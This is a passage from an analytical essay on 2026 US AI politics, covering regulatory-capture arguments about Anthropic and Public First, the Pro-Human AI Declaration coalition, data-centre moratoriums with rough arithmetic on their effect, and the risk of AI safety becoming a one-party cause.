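The two sets of concerns can also support each other. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that harms from existing systems may worsen other threats to humanity, which would give people who fear extinction a reason to address those harms. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* advises readers to assume that claims that one concern distracts from the other are false unless shown otherwise. That is too strong for institutions, where hardly anyone has measured the effect. A researcher could count hearings and news stories on discrimination before and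 after an event that drew attention to extinction, such as Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026. If discrimination's share of AI coverage fell but the number of hearings and stories about it rose, present harms would have gained from the wider interest.

Some of the harm may fall on the safety campaigns themselves. A former Virginia congressman running for the House again wrote in The New Republic that voters asked him about AI at every event in his first week, mostly about children, scams and work. He takes existential risk seriously, as did a watermelon grower who asked him about "rogue bots". But he thinks people in the technology world often raise it "to the exclusion of" dangers that voters know from their own lives, and that this makes it harder to build the coalition they need.

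### Do AI companies gain from safety rules?

Regulatory capture happens when companies gain control over the rules meant to restrain them, and sincere people can help them do it. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle gave the example of laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because the closures removed their legal competition for the day. Marc Andreessen applied this to AI in a 2023 essay, with worried campaigners as the Baptists and company executives who ask for regulation as the bootleggers. According to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), the belief that regulation protects established companies is common in his political network. Vice-President JD Vance called the industry's requests for regulation a "Trojan horse" (Los Angeles Times, *Americans want AI safety, Trump doesn’t. Guess who’s winning*, 2026).

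Rules can favour large companies because some costs don't depend on size. Suppose every developer had to pay $2 million a year for an outside audit. That would be 0.02% of revenue for a company earning $10 billion and 10% for one earning $20 million. But lawmakers can exempt small companies. The heaviest duties in California's 2025 safety law apply only to companies that develop the largest models and have revenue above $500 million, so most start-ups are exempt from them and the law mainly burdens a few very large companies.

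OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, the stronger California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Hindustan Times' *The debate over AI has taken over Washington* reports that the later laws in California and New York would have had higher penalties and more liability without opposition from groups such as Leading the Future, which OpenAI's president helps to fund. This is strong evidence against the idea that the industry as a whole invented the safety agenda for its own benefit. It doesn't rule out self-interest at Anthropic, since a rule could help one large company against the others.

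Anthropic is an obvious donor to examine because it has given about $40 million to Public First Action. It presents itself as the careful AI company, so a law requiring every company to adopt its existing practices would cost its rivals more. A federal standard would spare it from following many different state laws. Politicians supported by Public First's network may also be more willing to listen to Anthropic, its best-known donor. ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), summarising a Politico investigation, notes that the money came before Anthropic's expected stock market flotation, when a reputation for responsibility could be valuable.

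Anthropic's flotation also gives it a reason to avoid regulation. On the day after the midterms, shares in the data-centre company CoreWeave fell by about 9% and those in Iren by about 11%, according to International Business Times' *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress*. If investors react similarly to regulation when Anthropic sells its shares, the company could lose far more than $40 million. Anthropic also needs enormous computing power, so the limits on data centres that some of Public First's allies want would hurt it.

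Anthropic's relations with the government have been bad too. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused the company of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering. In March 2026 the Department of War designated it a supply chain risk, using laws intended for adversaries and saboteurs. A federal judge temporarily blocked one of the two designations (Center for AI Safety's *AISN #71*). The conflict grew out of a contract dispute, so it would be wrong to treat it as a result of Anthropic's funding of Public First.

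Adding up Anthropic's gains and losses can't establish its motive, because a sincere company and a calculating one would both support rules they could easily follow. Its position on rules that would burden it more than its rivals would be better evidence. Its record on SB 1047 is mixed. In 2024 it asked legislators to remove from the bill the power to penalise developers before any harm had occurred, and after they narrowed the bill it wrote that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. That was more support than its main competitors gave, but for a weaker bill. Private correspondence about the wording of later bills would be better evidence than its public endorsements.

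Public First's own conduct would be another test. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reports METR's complaint that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The reasons given were commercial sensitivity and the danger of helping others go faster, and these may be good reasons. But if Public First pressed for a law that let an independent body decide what to redact, over Anthropic's objections, it would be hard to call Public First the company's political arm.

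Sacks proposed a simpler test of a company's sincerity. In September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, Sacks told him to go ahead and slow down, since Anthropic was itself at the frontier (Saunders, 2026, *AIPolitics 29*). Stopping alone would prove that a company was serious, but a serious company might still refuse, because its competitors could overtake it and the danger would remain.

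Critics have more reason to watch any agreement among the companies. Saunders reports that Congress had already drafted an antitrust bill the AI laboratories wanted. If such a law let competitors agree on how fast to develop AI, it could help them avoid a dangerous race, or help them keep their lead over everyone else. Much would depend on whether public officials supervised the agreement and outsiders could see its terms.

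### What left, right, unions and churches could sign

Campaigners on existential risk are so few that they need allies. In March 2026 between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men, rallied outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. In January the Future of Life Institute had gathered about 90 political, religious and community leaders at a hotel in New Orleans. They arrived without knowing who else would be there, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Progressive activists and MAGA figures met in secret over AI fears*, which relays a report in *The Verge*. The institute had included technology executives in a 2017 conference but kept the industry out of this one.

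The result was *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a list of 33 principles published on 4 March. Supporters included the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, Progressive Democrats of America and the conservative Institute for Family Studies (Hardin, 2026, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*). By late November the website listed 908 individual signatories and 313 organisations. The individuals included at least one person from the AI industry, Mustafa Suleyman, who has run Microsoft's AI division.

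The signatories agreed that people must be able to override AI systems and shut them down. They wanted companies to test chatbots for harm to mental health before release, label AI-generated content and accept legal liability for defects. They rejected legal personhood for AI, government bailouts for AI companies and "undue influence" by those companies over their own regulation. They also repeated, almost word for word, the institute's October 2025 demand for a prohibition on superintelligence.

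Some of the principles give each group something it already wanted. Religious conservatives got the defence of family and faith communities, and the left got opposition to monopolies. On the hardest economic question, the signatories agreed only that the benefits of AI "should be shared broadly", without saying who should pay whom. None of the 33 principles mentions discrimination, policing, the treatment of the workers who label training data, or data centres. Gebru and Bender could reasonably say that their subjects were left out to get Steve Bannon's signature, though nobody has published the drafts that would show whether anyone proposed including them.

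The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the main American union federation, supported only "the spirit" of the principles and added its own statement. It asked for stronger collective bargaining, copyright protection and a voice for workers in AI research, and warned against discriminatory outcomes. It also rejected the idea that AI adoption is inevitable and stressed the technology's limitations. This emphasis on limitations is in tension with a ban on superintelligence, because supporters of the ban fear that AI may soon have very few limitations.

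On paper, the safety campaigners influenced the coalition more than it influenced them. The institute organised the meeting and got teachers, evangelicals and actors to endorse its main demand. But signing didn't commit anyone to work on all 33 principles. In September the institute held a Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, where Bannon and Bernie Sanders appeared with Coxon. Before the event, Randi Weingarten, the teachers' union president, told Curi that officials should make safety as important as innovation. Her example of a solution was an agreement with Microsoft to protect students' data, which is worthwhile but doesn't address loss of control.

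### Are data-centre limits a safety measure?

The coalition's priorities are most likely to diverge from the safety campaigners' on data centres. A week after the midterms, the Center for AI Safety argued that local limits on data centres would mostly move construction to other states or countries, while researchers kept finding more efficient algorithms. It wants rules on the development of dangerous AI itself. Its disagreement with Humans First, which its staff set up, is some evidence that Amy Kremer now runs Humans First independently.

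Companies can build elsewhere. The largest could shift to states with fewer restrictions, according to Politico, as quoted in The Week. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* reports that Google announced a $15 billion expansion of its data centres in Malaysia. If a dangerous model ran there, American regulators might find it harder to inspect.

The point about algorithms needs some arithmetic. Suppose, hypothetically, that the computing power used to train the largest models grows fourfold a year, and that better algorithms make each unit of computing three times as useful. Together they produce a twelvefold gain each year. If limits on construction cut the growth in computing to twofold, the yearly gain would be sixfold, and progress that used to take a year would take

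log 12 ÷ log 6 ≈ 1.4 years.

If computing stopped growing, it would take log 12 ÷ log 3, or about 2.3 years. On these numbers, even a complete freeze would slow progress by only a little more than half. The real effect could be larger because researchers need computing power to test new algorithms, or smaller because companies would build elsewhere.

Supporters can reply that such a delay would be valuable, and that the limits are already large enough to matter. Sunnucks, in *Blue blowout*, cites a count of 372 data-centre moratoriums in the United States and 43 permanent bans. International Business Times reports that Goldman Sachs warned short-term moratoriums could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American capacity. The moratoriums may not prevent that growth, and the estimate leaves out construction abroad, but no safety law in force has comparable reach.

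A bill by Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez tries to deal with relocation by stopping the construction of AI data centres throughout the United States and banning exports of AI chips to countries without comparable safeguards. No country has them yet, so the Center for AI Safety calls this a temporary ban on all AI chip exports. Congress could lift the moratorium only by passing further laws, one of which would require the government to approve AI products before release. This makes the moratorium a way to bargain for rules on AI itself, but Congress would first have to pass something much more drastic than the rules it has so far refused to pass.

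The other reply is that fights over data centres build political power. The governor-elect of Wisconsin, the Democrat David Crowley, opposed any moratorium until his Republican opponent attacked him as too lenient, and then he supported one (Levy, in *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections*). Voters seldom change a politician's position that fast. But after the election Crowley discussed disclosure of water and energy use, community consent and protection from higher electricity bills, none of which would make a dangerous model safer.

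Companies can also meet such demands. OpenAI published commitments to the communities around its data centres within days of the election, and International Business Times cites a report that it plans to rename the centres "AI compute campuses". If AI companies paid for their own electricity and saved water, many of the people who came to the July protests would have got what they wanted. Saunders points out that in September, while Republican leaders in the House were telling AI companies to take responsibility for safety themselves, the AI bill they scheduled for a vote concerned who pays for a substation. Safety campaigners who join these fights therefore need a demand about AI models in the same bill or pledge, before their allies get what they want and stop campaigning.

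### Becoming one party's cause

The coalition's success in the midterms created another danger, because most of the winners belonged to one party. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, reported that worry about AI was not tied to either party in November 2025. Ten months later, Trump was calling AI risk a "hoax" and people who wanted a slowdown "treasonists". The Republican speaker of the House was warning that hasty rules would lose the race to China, while the Democratic leaders in both chambers wanted urgent action.

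Voters are less divided than their leaders. In September the Associated Press found that about 60% supported limits on new data centres, with little difference between the parties. But about two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about AI's effects on the environment, compared with four in ten Republicans (Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*). Trump's voters are also particularly likely to want the United States to keep its lead over China (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). A campaign that presents AI regulation as environmental protection may therefore lose Republicans who would have accepted the same rule for another reason.

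One party's backing is still a large advantage, because Democrats can now decide what reaches the floor of either chamber. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, points out that Congress can question AI companies under oath and attach provisions to bills the president can hardly refuse, such as the defence budget. But Democrats don't agree on what to do with this power. One party insider told Irwin and colleagues, "There is no plan," and they describe one camp that wants moratoriums and worker protection, another that wants modest disclosure rules, and a third that backs the safety groups' demands for independent audits and limits on chip exports.

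Some campaigners think the fear of polarisation is exaggerated. garrison (2026), in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, argues that adopting a popular position makes politicians look better without making the position less popular. He notes that Trump retreated on tariffs after fierce partisan criticism, and that right-wing commentators who despise Sanders agreed with him about surveillance cameras. So far the polls on AI support garrison's view, since most Republicans still wanted more regulation in October despite Trump's posts. But in the tariff example a president abandoned his own unpopular policy, which is easier than signing a law his opponents wrote.

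Views on climate change split along party lines, and the same could happen with AI. Trump has likened the AI "hoax" to a "Global Warming Scam". In the late 1990s about half of both Democrats and Republicans told Gallup that global warming had already begun. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats said so, but only about four in ten Republicans did. The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula later found that Republican doubts tended to grow after news coverage carried more messages from Democratic politicians. If AI follows the same course, prominent Democratic support could itself put Republicans off, though garrison thinks this won't happen.

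The parallel with climate campaigns isn't exact, because oil and coal companies employ many people in Republican states and had decades to build ties with the party, whereas a data centre employs few people once it is running. Several Republican senators, including Josh Hawley, have also led efforts to regulate AI. But AI campaigners have less room to rely on one party than climate campaigners did. In 2022 Democrats passed their largest climate law without a single Republican vote, using a procedure for budget bills that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Three years later Republicans used the same procedure to repeal much of it. Most AI safety rules aren't budget measures, so they couldn't pass that way.

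An ordinary bill needs 60 votes in the Senate. By Wiblin's count, Democrats will have 56 Senate seats and at least 250 in the House. If they all voted for a safety bill, they would still need four Republican senators to pass it, and 11 Republican senators and up to 40 House Republicans to override a veto. Brad Carson of Public First told Hindustan Times that winning Republican support may mean compromising on whether a bill covers only existential risks or also liability and children's use of chatbots. If Democrats choose the narrower bill, people who campaign on present harms will have a much better example of existential risk distracting from those harms than any that Hoes and Gilardi tested.
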